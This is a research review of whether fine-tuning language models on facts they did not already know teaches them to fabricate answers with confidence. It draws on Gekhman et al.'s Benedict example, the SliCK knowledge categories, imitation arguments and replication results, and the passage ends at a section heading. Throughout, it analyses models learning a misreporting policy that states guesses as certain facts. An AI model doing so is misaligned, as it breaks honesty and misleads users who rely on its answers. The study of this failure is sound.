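# Fine-tuning language models on facts they do not know, and whether it teaches confident assertion

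## The question and the terms it needs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage of training in which a language model learns to reproduce answers written by someone else. Some of those answers contain facts the model could not have supplied itself. Several research groups have found that a model trained on such answers produces more false statements afterward, but they disagree about what the model learned that causes this.

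In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had not yet been fine-tuned, questions including "Where is Benedict located?" Benedict is a small unincorporated community in Hubbard County, Minnesota. The model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the right one. If a developer then fine-tuned the model on the correct answer until it replied "Hubbard County" every time, what would it have learned?

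The model may have learned just a fact about Benedict. But it may also have learned to name a county whenever a question asks for the location of an obscure place, whether or not anything stored in the model points to that county. Its answer about Benedict would be the same in either case. The difference would appear when it is asked about another small town, where a model that learned only the fact would do no worse than before, but one that also learned the habit would name a county anyway.

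### Pretraining, fine-tuning and imitation

A language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Pretraining adjusts these parameters to make the network better at predicting what comes next in a huge body of text. Any facts it learns are a by-product of this training and are spread through the parameters. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to be an assistant. Developers can still get answers from it by first showing it a few sample questions and answers.

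SFT supplies some of that training, with far less data. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a good answer, and adjusts the parameters to make those answers more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(answer | question) over all the pairs. For Benedict, each pass makes "Hubbard" more likely to follow the question and "County" more likely to follow "Hubbard". Improbable answers add more to the sum than probable ones, so they move the parameters more. But the formula has no term for whether the base model could have answered, so a fact it has had since pretraining and a fact it has never produced are the same kind of target.

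Researchers also call this behavior cloning. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, defines the term as collecting demonstrations from human experts and training a system to make those demonstrations as likely as possible. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treats "learning from demonstrations" as another name for supervised learning. The term "behavior cloning" is useful because it draws attention to the demonstrator, who may know more than the system that copies them. The original argument that SFT teaches confident guessing starts from that difference in knowledge.

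One way to close the gap would be to write only answers the model already knows. According to The Decoder, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2023 talk that this would be ideal, but that the people who write training answers usually have no idea what the network knows. He saw the same difficulty when another AI model writes the answers, which is now common practice.

A base model contains no list of the facts it knows. Developers often keep the pretraining text private, and Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) argue in *Alignment for Honesty* that even full access to it would not show what a model knows. Models do not memorize everything they train on, and a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. The wrong answers about Benedict, for example, do not rule out that the town appeared several times in PaLM's pretraining text and that the model retained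 too little to recall it. The boundary between known and unknown facts also differs from model to model, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*. If a developer uses one file of training answers for a small model and a large one, some of the answers will be new only to the small one.

Researchers estimate what a model knows from its behavior. In this literature, a fact counts as unknown if the base model does not produce it under repeated questioning, though the exact test varies by study. This definition is workable, but *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) objects that inconsistent answers can reflect trouble with expressing knowledge rather than a lack of it. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stick to What You Know* that what a base model "knows", in the sense that matters for training, can include false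 beliefs from its pretraining text.

### Two events that share the name hallucination

The usual word for a language model's false statements is "hallucination", and papers on fine-tuning use it for at least two different events.

Fabrication is answering with nothing to go on, as the fine-tuned model would if it named a county for another small town that the base model could never place. The fault lies in replying at all. Forgetting is when fine-tuning causes the model to get a question wrong that it could answer before. For example, PaLM 2-S correctly named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind before fine-tuning, so it would be forgetting if the fine-tuned model gave a different name.

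Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, define hallucination as forgetting and explicitly distinguish it from errors caused by gaps in pretraining. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, study fabrication, which they describe as plausible but wrong replies to questions outside the model's knowledge, where it should have expressed uncertainty. Becker and colleagues count generated claims that contradict real-world facts, which includes both kinds of error. Yang and colleagues measure lost answers separately because they consider forgetting different from dishonesty.

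This matters when comparing results, because two papers can both report that a method "reduces hallucinations" but measure different things. A method that preserves every fact the model already knew may leave it just as likely to invent a county for a town it has never been able to place. A model can also learn to abstain (to say "I don't know") on unfamiliar questions but lose many of the answers it used to give. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of fabrication, because an abstention and an invented county both score zero.

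### Truthfulness and honesty

Speakers are truthful when what they say matches the world, and honest when it matches what they believe. Truthfulness and honesty usually occur together, but neither requires the other.

A model can be honest without being truthful. Yang and colleagues describe one whose training text says that Abraham Lincoln was the first president of the United States. If it then names Lincoln as the first president, it reports what it has learned, but what it has learned is wrong. A witness who believes the getaway car was blue, but testifies that it was red to protect a friend, is truthful without being honest if the car was in fact red. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) calls this an "erroneous lie".

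Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many benchmarks presented as measures of honesty instead measure accuracy, meaning whether the model's beliefs are correct. A model that doesn't know the answers and says so can score badly on such a test.

The meaning of "holds" is normally clear enough for people, but not for language models. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs about the world. They note that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge, and they use the word in its everyday sense. That sense works for Lincoln but less well for the base model's "Louisiana", which may not have been a belief at all.

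Definitions of dishonesty disagree about this case. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), dishonesty means asserting something contrary to what the system internally believes, while a system that fails to form accurate beliefs is merely incompetent. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* defines dishonesty more broadly, so that a speaker is dishonest if they do not believe what they assert. A model with no view about Benedict that flatly answers "Louisiana" is dishonest under the second definition but not the first, because it does not believe its answer but holds no belief that the answer contradicts.

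Li and colleagues split honesty into self-knowledge and self-expression. A language model has self-knowledge if it contains information that separates the questions it can answer from those it cannot. Self-expression is conveying what it knows faithfully in its replies. A model that invents a county could lack self-knowledge, with no usable internal sign that Benedict is unfamiliar, or it could have such a sign but fail at self-expression because the sign doesn't affect its reply.

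### Four accounts of what the model learns

If the fine-tuned model puts another small town in the wrong county without expressing any doubt, at least four different changes could have caused the error.

The model may have acquired a misreporting policy, a learned way of answering that conveys knowledge or confidence its internal state does not support. If every training example ends in an answer and none in "I don't know", then answering is the one behaviour that all the examples reinforce. Becker and colleagues observe that SFT teaches content and also shapes when a model answers, how much detail it gives and how confidently it speaks. On this account, the model keeps its facts and its self-knowledge, and fine-tuning changes only the link between that self-knowledge and what the model says.

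If so, the damage should be quick to undo. A little further training, with answers where the model knows and abstentions where it does not, should restore the old caution, because the model still has the information needed to tell the two kinds of question apart. Shi and colleagues therefore treat fast recovery as evidence for this account. But a model can also learn in a few steps to say "I don't know" to nearly everything, so fast recovery is evidence only if the model abstains on the questions it can't answer and still answers the others. Kaplan and colleagues make a second prediction from the same account. If the model has learned to always answer, it should not matter much what the unknown facts are about or what the names in them look like, since any unknown fact teaches this equally well.

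Training might instead leave the model with a false belief. Because the fact about Benedict is true, the false belief would have to be a side effect. For instance, training the model to answer "Hubbard County" might also lead it to firmly associate that county with some other town. The reply would then be what Yang and colleagues call a faithful hallucination, an output that matches the model's own knowledge but not the world. It would be honest but untruthful, like the answer about Lincoln.

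A model that holds a false belief about a town's location should name the same county however the question is worded. The base model gave different states for Benedict, which suggests guessing. The model should also draw inferences from the belief. If it believes a town is in Hubbard County, it should say the town is in Minnesota when asked for the state, and use Minnesota's laws when asked about speed limits there. The inference test is stronger evidence of belief, since a model can repeat a memorized string consistently without connecting it to anything else. Failing either test is not decisive. As Yang and colleagues note, rewording a question can also make a model fail to recall facts it does know.

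The third candidate is damaged recall. The model used to place the town correctly and no longer can because of interference, the corruption of stored facts by updates that teach new facts about similar subjects. Teaching the model about Benedict should therefore endanger what it knows about places with similar names or descriptions, but not what it knows about the founder of Science of Mind. Kaplan and colleagues contrast this with a cruder explanation, that the model runs out of capacity. In that case, losses should be spread broadly and grow with the number of new facts, whatever those facts resemble. Kaplan and colleagues also allow that the old fact may still be in the parameters and that the model has only lost the ability to retrieve it. Either way, damaged recall directly explains forgetting, but it is much less useful for explaining why a model would invent an answer to a question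 it never could answer.

The training may instead have damaged the model's self-knowledge. In that case, the model invents a county because nothing inside it marks the town as unfamiliar any longer. Repair should then be slow, because there is no intact signal to reconnect. Shi and colleagues argue that earlier repair methods, which retrain the whole network on large datasets, rest on the unstated assumption that this kind of damage has occurred. A more direct prediction is that the signal should be weaker after fine-tuning than before.

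To check that, researchers have to examine the model's activations, the values its layers compute while processing a question, rather than what it writes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples to predict a property, such as whether the question is answerable, from those activations. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain this information, although the model may not use it when it replies.

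Probes are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen answerable question above a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly. Fine-tuning that damages self-knowledge should therefore lower the AUROC toward 0.5, while fine-tuning that teaches a misreporting policy should leave it roughly unchanged.

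More than one of these accounts can apply to a single wrong answer. Interference might make the model forget the name Ernest Holmes. A misreporting policy might then lead it to give another name where it would once have expressed doubt, even though a probe could still detect that it can no longer answer the question. Restoring the lost name would correct that answer but leave the policy in place, so the model could still give wrong names when asked about other small towns.

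## Why imitating a better-informed teacher should produce confident guesses

The argument that imitation teaches a misreporting policy predates the experiments that test it. Leo Gao made it in 2021, and John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg made similar arguments in April 2023. All three asked what a model would learn to do if it became very good at imitating someone who knows more than it does.

### Guessing what the teacher knows

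Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* begins with a model that can ask its user for information. A human demonstrator with good common sense rarely needs to ask about everyday matters. A model that copies the demonstrator will ask just as rarely, even if it lacks that common sense, so it will often act without information the demonstrator had. Gao argued that this is equivalent to guessing the missing information and acting as confidently as if the model had observed it.

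The reasoning takes only a little probability. Let q be a question, a the teacher's reply, and z whatever the teacher knows that the model does not. For Benedict, z is the town's location. The teacher's replies follow P(a | q, z), so a teacher who knows that Benedict is in Hubbard County almost always says so. The model sees q but not z. The quantity that SFT lowers, the average of −log p(a | q), is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the teacher gives each reply, as far as the model can tell the questions apart. Those frequencies are an average over the possible values of z:

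P(a | q) = Σ_z P(z | q) P(a | q, z)

The right-hand side also describes a way to generate a reply in two steps. The first step draws a value of z according to its probability given the question, and the second samples a reply from a teacher who knows that value. A model that samples from P(a | q) produces replies in the same proportions as this procedure, whether or not the network carries out the two steps. Uncertainty about z affects only which value is drawn, and the reply is then worded as a teacher with no doubt about z would word it.

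It makes sense to speak of the probability of Benedict's location, even though the town has only one, if the model can't distinguish Benedict from hundreds of other small towns it knows equally little about. The training answers for such towns name many different counties, and the model can only learn the mixture. Gao makes a similar point about arithmetic. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator has all the same information, but if it copies how often the demonstrator uses a calculator, it will use one too rarely.

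*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) proves the averaging result for agents that learn to act by copying a teacher, assuming that the student can represent any behavior its information allows and that training finds the best one. The paper illustrates the problem with four doors. One gives 1 point but needs a code, which the student could learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2, and their positions change each time. A teacher who knows where the 2 points are always opens that door. A student who copies this teacher opens one of the three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. It could have earned 1 point by learning the code, but the teacher never demonstrates that safe choice. "I don't know" is a similarly safe choice for a language model, and a well-informed teacher seldom has reason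 to say it.

### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a teacher answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 10, and a model trained to imitate it knows 50 of those 90 answers. Of the 50 questions the model doesn't know, the teacher answers 40 and declines 10. If the model can't tell which of those 50 the teacher knew, the best imitation is to answer each with probability 0.8 and decline with probability 0.2, so it will guess on about 40 and decline about 10.

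If the model's guesses are right 5% of the time, 2 of the 40 will be correct and 38 will be false but stated confidently. The model gives 90 answers, as many as the teacher, but about 42% of them are false. A model that declined all 50 would have lost only 2 correct answers and made no false statements.

Even if the model knew which questions the teacher could answer, it would decline the same 10 questions as the teacher but still guess on the other 40 and get 38 wrong. The number of falsehoods depends mainly on how much more the teacher knows. With the same model, a teacher who answered only 70 questions would produce 19 falsehoods, and one who answered all 100 would produce about 48. A more knowledgeable teacher therefore leads to more falsehoods unless the model also learns the new facts.

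### Where the uncertainty goes

The model's probabilities can still reflect its uncertainty. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, studied a language model that learns to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself that has seen extra material, such as a worked solution. They proved that the best imitation is again an average over what the teacher might have seen, and that its probabilities are at least as spread out as the teacher's are on average. A model that has learned the mixture for small towns might give "Hubbard County" a probability of 5%, and that county might be the right answer 5% of the time. The model's probabilities would then be well calibrated, but the user would read a sentence that names one county without expressing any doubt.

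The equivalence with guessing holds when the software samples replies according to their probabilities. If it instead picks the most probable next word each time, the result depends on phrasing. In the example, "I don't know" has a probability of 0.2, and the other 0.8 is split among guesses that name many different places, so "I don't know" may well be the most probable complete reply. But if all the guesses start with "It is in", that opening has a probability of 0.8, so the software will pick it and the reply will have to name a place.

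Once a model has named a place, the rest of its reply tends to support that guess. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that imitates the expert without this information picks a box at random. But in all its training examples the chosen box held the prize, so the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is and predicts with certainty that it will find it. In the same way, a model that has just named a town's county predicts its next words from training text in which the writer knew the location. It may go on to describe the town's surroundings to fit the guessed county.

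Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested whether a teacher's certainty carries over to a student's stated confidence. They had models state their confidence as a number, then trained each model to match a copy of itself that could see extra material, such as an expert demonstration. On science questions, the average stated confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.897 to 0.972. Its accuracy rose more, from 31.0% to 49.1%. The gap between average confidence and accuracy narrowed in every setting the paper reports, although the paper describes overconfidence as getting worse.

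Their tool-use tests provide better support for the argument. After training, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence averaged 0.996, and its correct replies had strictly higher confidence than its wrong ones in only 8.5% of comparisons, down from 39.6%. However, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct improved on this measure, from 35.1% to 50.3%. These results are also only indirect evidence about SFT, because the training method was different. The student was trained on replies it generated itself, and the loss mainly penalized it for giving high probability to words to which the teacher gave low probability. This favors narrow distributions more than SFT does.

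### Schulman's and Goldberg's versions

Schulman made his argument in a public lecture at UC Berkeley, covered in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, he described a language model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning teaches the model a function that works on this graph and outputs words. If a training example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi", a model that already has this fact learns only to output what it knows. If another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo", and that fact is not in the graph, the model learns to answer without knowing, even though the training answer is correct.

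Goldberg wrote up Schulman's argument and extended it. He limited it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, not requests to summarize a supplied text or write a story. When the model knows the training answer, SFT encourages it to retrieve similar answers in the future. When it doesn't, it may only memorize that question and answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but not very useful. But developers want models to generalize from training examples, and he argued that a model that generalizes from answers it doesn't know learns to make things up, which is why he wrote that supervised training "teaches the model to lie".

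The same mismatch can also make a model say too little. Gao noted that a model that knows more than its demonstrator may learn to ignore its extra knowledge and make decisions no better than the demonstrator's. He considered this less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate the model. In Schulman's version, according to The Decoder, training on incorrect answers can teach a model to withhold information. A model whose teacher knows more geography but less chemistry than it does might both invent counties and decline questions about compounds it knows well.

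*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews methods in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. It proposes that the teacher's extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorize it. A student may be able to work out a step in a proof from the problem, but it can't work out the county from the name Benedict, so obscure facts are close to the worst case for imitation.

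### Models trained on a stronger model's answers

In early 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on answers generated by OpenAI's stronger models, which was much cheaper than paying people to write them. Alpaca was trained this way. Schulman predicted that such models would hallucinate more often, since they contain fewer facts than the models they copy. Goldberg agreed, and added that they might also learn to decline questions they could answer if the stronger model had declined them.

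In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations and tested them on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Accuracy fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Meanwhile, the share of replies that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

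This is what we would expect from the argument, and Gudibande and colleagues cite Gao, Goldberg and Schulman when they suggest avoiding new knowledge in fine-tuning. But the experiment by Gudibande and colleagues did not separate training answers the model already knew from those it didn't, and a model could pick up ChatGPT's tone from the answers it knew. They themselves attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests.

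They also trained the same LLaMA models on about 6,000 ChatGPT-generated examples that resembled Natural Questions. Accuracy rose to 22% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger, close to ChatGPT's 31%. ChatGPT was also better informed than these models, so imitating a better-informed teacher does not always lower accuracy. This training could still have increased fabrication, which accuracy does not measure.

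### Whether the model simply learns the answer

Commenters on Goldberg's post objected that training the model to say "Solo" makes it more likely to say "Solo" the next time someone asks about the film, which is what the developer wanted. One commenter thought Schulman's picture made sense if fine-tuning changed only the last layers of the network and left the stored facts alone. But developers often update all the parameters. The commenter argued that this changes the stored knowledge as well as the outputs, so it is essentially more pretraining, which people don't claim teaches models to lie. Another commenter doubted that even updating only the last layers would leave the stored facts unchanged.

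The objection is right about the trained question. If SFT teaches the model that the film is called *Solo*, the model is no longer guessing when it says so. In the 100-question example, a model that learned all 40 missing answers would make no false statements on those questions. The 38 falsehoods appear only on new questions with the same mix of known and unknown answers, and only if the model has learned something general from the training examples. Goldberg wrote that his argument "provably holds", but the mathematics proves only what the best imitator would do on such questions, not that fine-tuning a real network on a few thousand examples produces that imitator.

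There is a reason to expect some generalization, though. Before the model has memorized where Benedict is, it can still improve its prediction by learning to name a county. The United States has roughly 3,000 counties, so a random choice gives "Hubbard County" a probability of about 1 in 3,000, much higher than it would get from a model that was about to say "I don't know". Learning to name a county improves predictions for every unknown location in the training file, while memorizing Benedict's location helps with only one. A model could therefore acquire the habit of guessing early and the individual facts later, and have both by the end of training. Gekhman and colleagues later tested whether this happens by varying the share of unknown facts in the training data.

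Pretraining is also imitation, and the people who wrote the text often knew things the model does not. Gao treated prompting GPT-3 as a form of behavior cloning and thought this problem already affected GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ortega and colleagues also apply their analysis to pretrained language models. On this view, a base model that places Benedict in Louisiana is already guessing, and SFT changes whom the model imitates. Web text includes people who admit they have no idea and questions that nobody answers, both of which are missing from a fine-tuning file where every question has a confident, correct answer.

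### Whether the model can detect its own ignorance

The 100-question example assumed that the model could tell its 50 known questions from its 50 unknown ones, since it declined only questions it could not answer. Without this self-knowledge, it could only copy the teacher's overall rate and decline 10% of all the questions. It would decline about 5 questions it could have answered and guess on about 45 it could not, getting about 43 of those wrong. Self-knowledge therefore reduces the number of wrong answers only from about 43 to 38. Imitation rewards the model for using self-knowledge to match how often the teacher declines, but not for reporting its own ignorance.

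A user could hardly tell these two models apart, but they would respond very differently to new training. Suppose a developer changes the training answer to "I don't know" for the 50 questions the model can't answer. A model with self-knowledge can learn to decline those and answer the rest, which eliminates its false answers. A model without self-knowledge can learn only that half the questions get "I don't know". It would decline about 25 questions it could have answered, and guess on about 25 it can't answer, getting about 24 of those wrong.

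According to The Decoder, Schulman said that models seem able to estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions. He proposed adding training examples in which the model expresses uncertainty, challenges a false premise or admits an error. Imitation could teach a model how to do these things, but he thought it would need reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own replies, to learn when to do them. The averaging formula shows why imitation has trouble teaching this. A teacher says "I don't know" when the teacher doesn't know, so the model learns little about the limits of its own knowledge.

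## What training on unknown facts does to accuracy

If the argument from imitation is right, a model should state more falsehoods when its training answers contain more facts it did not know. To test this, researchers need to identify which training answers the model could already have given, and build training sets that differ only in how many answers it could not have given. The experiments with ChatGPT's answers did neither. Gekhman and colleagues did both, and several later studies reuse their method.

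### Sorting facts by how reliably a model recalls them

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a public dataset of facts from Wikidata, a free online database. Each fact links a subject to an answer through a relation, such as a place's location or a company's founder. All questions about one relation have the same wording, so the question about Benedict differs from other location questions only in the name.

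Gekhman and colleagues call their test of knowledge SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. For each question, they give the base model ten prompts. Each prompt contains four randomly chosen questions about the same relation, with their correct answers, followed by the question itself. The examples show the model what format to use. The researchers use ten sets of examples because the model's answer can change with the examples.

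The model answers each prompt 17 times. One answer is greedy, meaning that the software picks the most probable next word at every step. For the other 16, the software samples words at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that sometimes lets a less probable word through. This gives 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly, and the counts place each fact in one of four categories:

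| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example question | What the base model answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes (correct) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Belmopan, Punta Gorda (correct) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Film director, actor, musician, journalist (correct) |
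| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

For PaLM 2-S, 36% of the facts were Unknown, 24% HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown and 17% WeaklyKnown.

A single correct answer in 170 is enough to keep a fact out of the Unknown category. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes answers correctly must have some association with the fact. The model therefore probably doesn't know the facts labeled Unknown, but it is less certain that it knows those labeled WeaklyKnown. For example, it could have guessed that Scott McGrew is a journalist because that is a common occupation.

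Two checks suggest that the categories are usable. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on one category at a time, and none of these models answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the test twice on the same model without training it between runs. About 9% of the HighlyKnown facts were reclassified as MaybeKnown, and none moved to a lower category. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation if a model stops producing a HighlyKnown answer altogether after fine-tuning.

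### Training files with more and fewer unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on questions about 12 relations. Every training file had 6,142 questions, and when they varied the share of Unknown facts, they kept the mix of relations the same. They tested each model on 10,481 other questions about the same relations, so a model could not answer them by memorizing the training answers.

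Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, by which time the model answered every training question correctly, a point the paper calls convergence. The paper also reports results at early stopping, when accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs.

The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At early stopping, it had learned most of the known facts in its training file but only a small part of the Unknown ones. Training on files with more Unknown facts led to lower test accuracy, regardless of how long training lasted. That alone does not show that Unknown facts do harm, because each one replaced a known fact that might have helped.

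To isolate the effect of the Unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues removed them from each training set and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference to accuracy. At convergence, models trained on the full sets were less accurate than those trained on the reduced sets, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Long training on the reduced sets did little damage, so the number of epochs alone did not cause the drop.

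The damage is easiest to see in models trained on one category only. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly:

| Training facts | When tested | All questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | Early stopping | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| HighlyKnown | Convergence | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
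| MaybeKnown | Early stopping | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| MaybeKnown | Convergence | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| Unknown | Early stopping | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Unknown | Convergence | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

When the model was trained only on Unknown facts, its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly with every prompt, fell from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% at convergence. The test had 2,464 of these questions, so the model answered about 980 fewer of them correctly. It also gave about 440 fewer correct answers to MaybeKnown questions and about 200 more in the two lowest categories.

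Training on MaybeKnown facts worked best, raising accuracy on MaybeKnown questions without lowering it much on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use the knowledge it already has and is a poor way to add more.

### How much each learned fact costs

After every epoch, Gekhman and colleagues recorded the test accuracy and counted how many known and Unknown training facts the model had learned so far. They then fitted a linear formula to the results from all the files with different shares of Unknown facts:

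Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (Unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Learning known facts helps, and learning Unknown facts hurts by a similar amount.

If half the facts in the training file are Unknown, a model that has learned all the known facts and none of the Unknown ones should score 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or 40.55%. Learning all the Unknown facts as well should lower its score by 8.3 × 0.5, or 4.15 points, to 36.4%. The real model's score fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence.

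The formula predicts the size of the fall almost exactly, but both of its accuracy figures are about 2.4 points too low. The agreement on the fall is also a little lucky, because the real model had already learned a few of the Unknown facts by the early-stopping point. The fit is looser at the extreme, where the formula predicts 28.6% for a model that has learned a file of only Unknown facts, and the actual figure was 25.8%.

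### Questions about unrelated relations

Gekhman and colleagues also tested the models on seven relations that were absent from the training files, such as who founded an organization or who wrote a book. They had set aside 12 relations but dropped five that were too close to the training questions. For example, they dropped place of death because the training files included questions about where people were born.

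The same pattern appeared, more weakly, on relations that were not in the training data. The coefficient was 3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown facts, with an intercept of 36.2%. Going by the coefficients, about 36% of the harm carried over to these new relations. The largest drops in accuracy were about 6 points, compared with about 14 on the relations from training.

A model that learns where many unfamiliar towns are may get worse at naming the founders of organizations, although the two kinds of fact are largely unrelated. Gekhman and colleagues take this as further support for the view that the model learns the behavior of giving answers that have no basis in what it knows. This behavior would be the misreporting policy that Schulman and Goldberg predicted.

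### Guessing or forgetting

The experiment does not establish that training on unknown facts teaches confident assertion. Training examples showed the model how to decline in only one run, where Gekhman and colleagues changed the answers for Unknown facts to "I don't know". In the half-and-half mix, the model answered 100% of the test questions both at early stopping and at convergence, so answering more often cannot explain why its accuracy fell.

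The score also barely reflects fabrication, because the base model already got the Unknown questions wrong, so inventing answers to them doesn't lower it. In an appendix, Gekhman and colleagues attribute differences in test accuracy to questions the base model could answer, and they define hallucination here as getting one of those wrong. Their definition covers both answers the fine-tuned model still holds but fails to give and answers it has completely forgotten.

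If the model learned to guess only about unfamiliar towns, its score would barely change. The near-neutral result at early stopping therefore does not rule out that the model forms this habit before it memorizes individual facts.

A habit of guessing could explain the lost answers only if the model guessed even when it has stored the answer, which is a stronger habit than the one in the original argument. Asked who founded Science of Mind, it would name a plausible religious leader instead of recalling Ernest Holmes. A model trained only on Unknown facts might learn this habit, since recalling stored facts never helped it in training. It is less clear why a model would learn it from a file where recall helps with half the answers.

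Forgetting explains the same losses more directly. The transfer to other relations does not rule it out, because fine-tuning updated all of the model's parameters, and changes that store the locations of towns could also disturb facts about founders. One would expect weaker damage to less similar facts from either forgetting or a habit that generalizes imperfectly.

The results contain one small sign of guessing. Between early stopping and convergence, the accuracy of the model trained on Unknown facts rose from 6.5% to 12.2% on WeaklyKnown questions and from 0.6% to 3.2% on Unknown ones. Forgetting alone should not produce new correct answers. A model that had learned which answers are common for each relation would sometimes guess correctly, and would improve most on the questions it had known least about. But the extra training might also have helped the model recall weakly stored facts.

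### The same test on other models

Gekhman and colleagues list their use of a single model as a limitation. Kaplan and colleagues, including Gekhman, repeated the experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown training facts. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions left out of training peaked at 93% in the first one or two epochs, then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 95%. In two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell to 85–86%, compared with 95–97% after training on known facts alone.

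Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less firmly. On MaybeKnown questions, the small model's accuracy dropped from about 64% to 43%. The pattern was again reversed on WeaklyKnown questions, where the model trained on the mixture got about 14% right, compared with 4–5% for the one trained only on HighlyKnown facts.

Training on unknown facts can lower accuracy substantially even when it stops early. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained five Llama models for a single epoch and sorted facts by how often the base model completed them correctly. Llama-3-8B scored 83.5% on the best-known questions after training on 1,920 facts it had never completed correctly, and 93.2% after training on 1,920 of the best-known facts. The gap was wider for the larger Llama-3-70B, which scored 72.1% and 89.8%. Training on the unknown facts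 also led to lower accuracy on topics absent from training, by about 8 points for the 8B model and 7 points for the 70B model.

Ye and colleagues trained the Llama models for only one epoch, but they updated the parameters after every 8 examples, whereas Gekhman and colleagues did so after every 128. The single epoch therefore involved 240 updates, about as many as PaLM 2-S had received after five epochs. But the Llama models saw each of the 1,920 new facts only once and are unlikely to have memorized many of them, so some of the harm may come before a model has learned the new facts. That would fit a habit of guessing that forms early, though early updates could also have disturbed stored facts.

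The Llama results show the same small sign of guessing as the PaLM 2-S results. Training on never-completed facts gave the highest accuracy on test questions of that kind. For Llama-3-70B, this accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 0.9% after training on the best-known facts.

### When a whole type of question is unfamiliar

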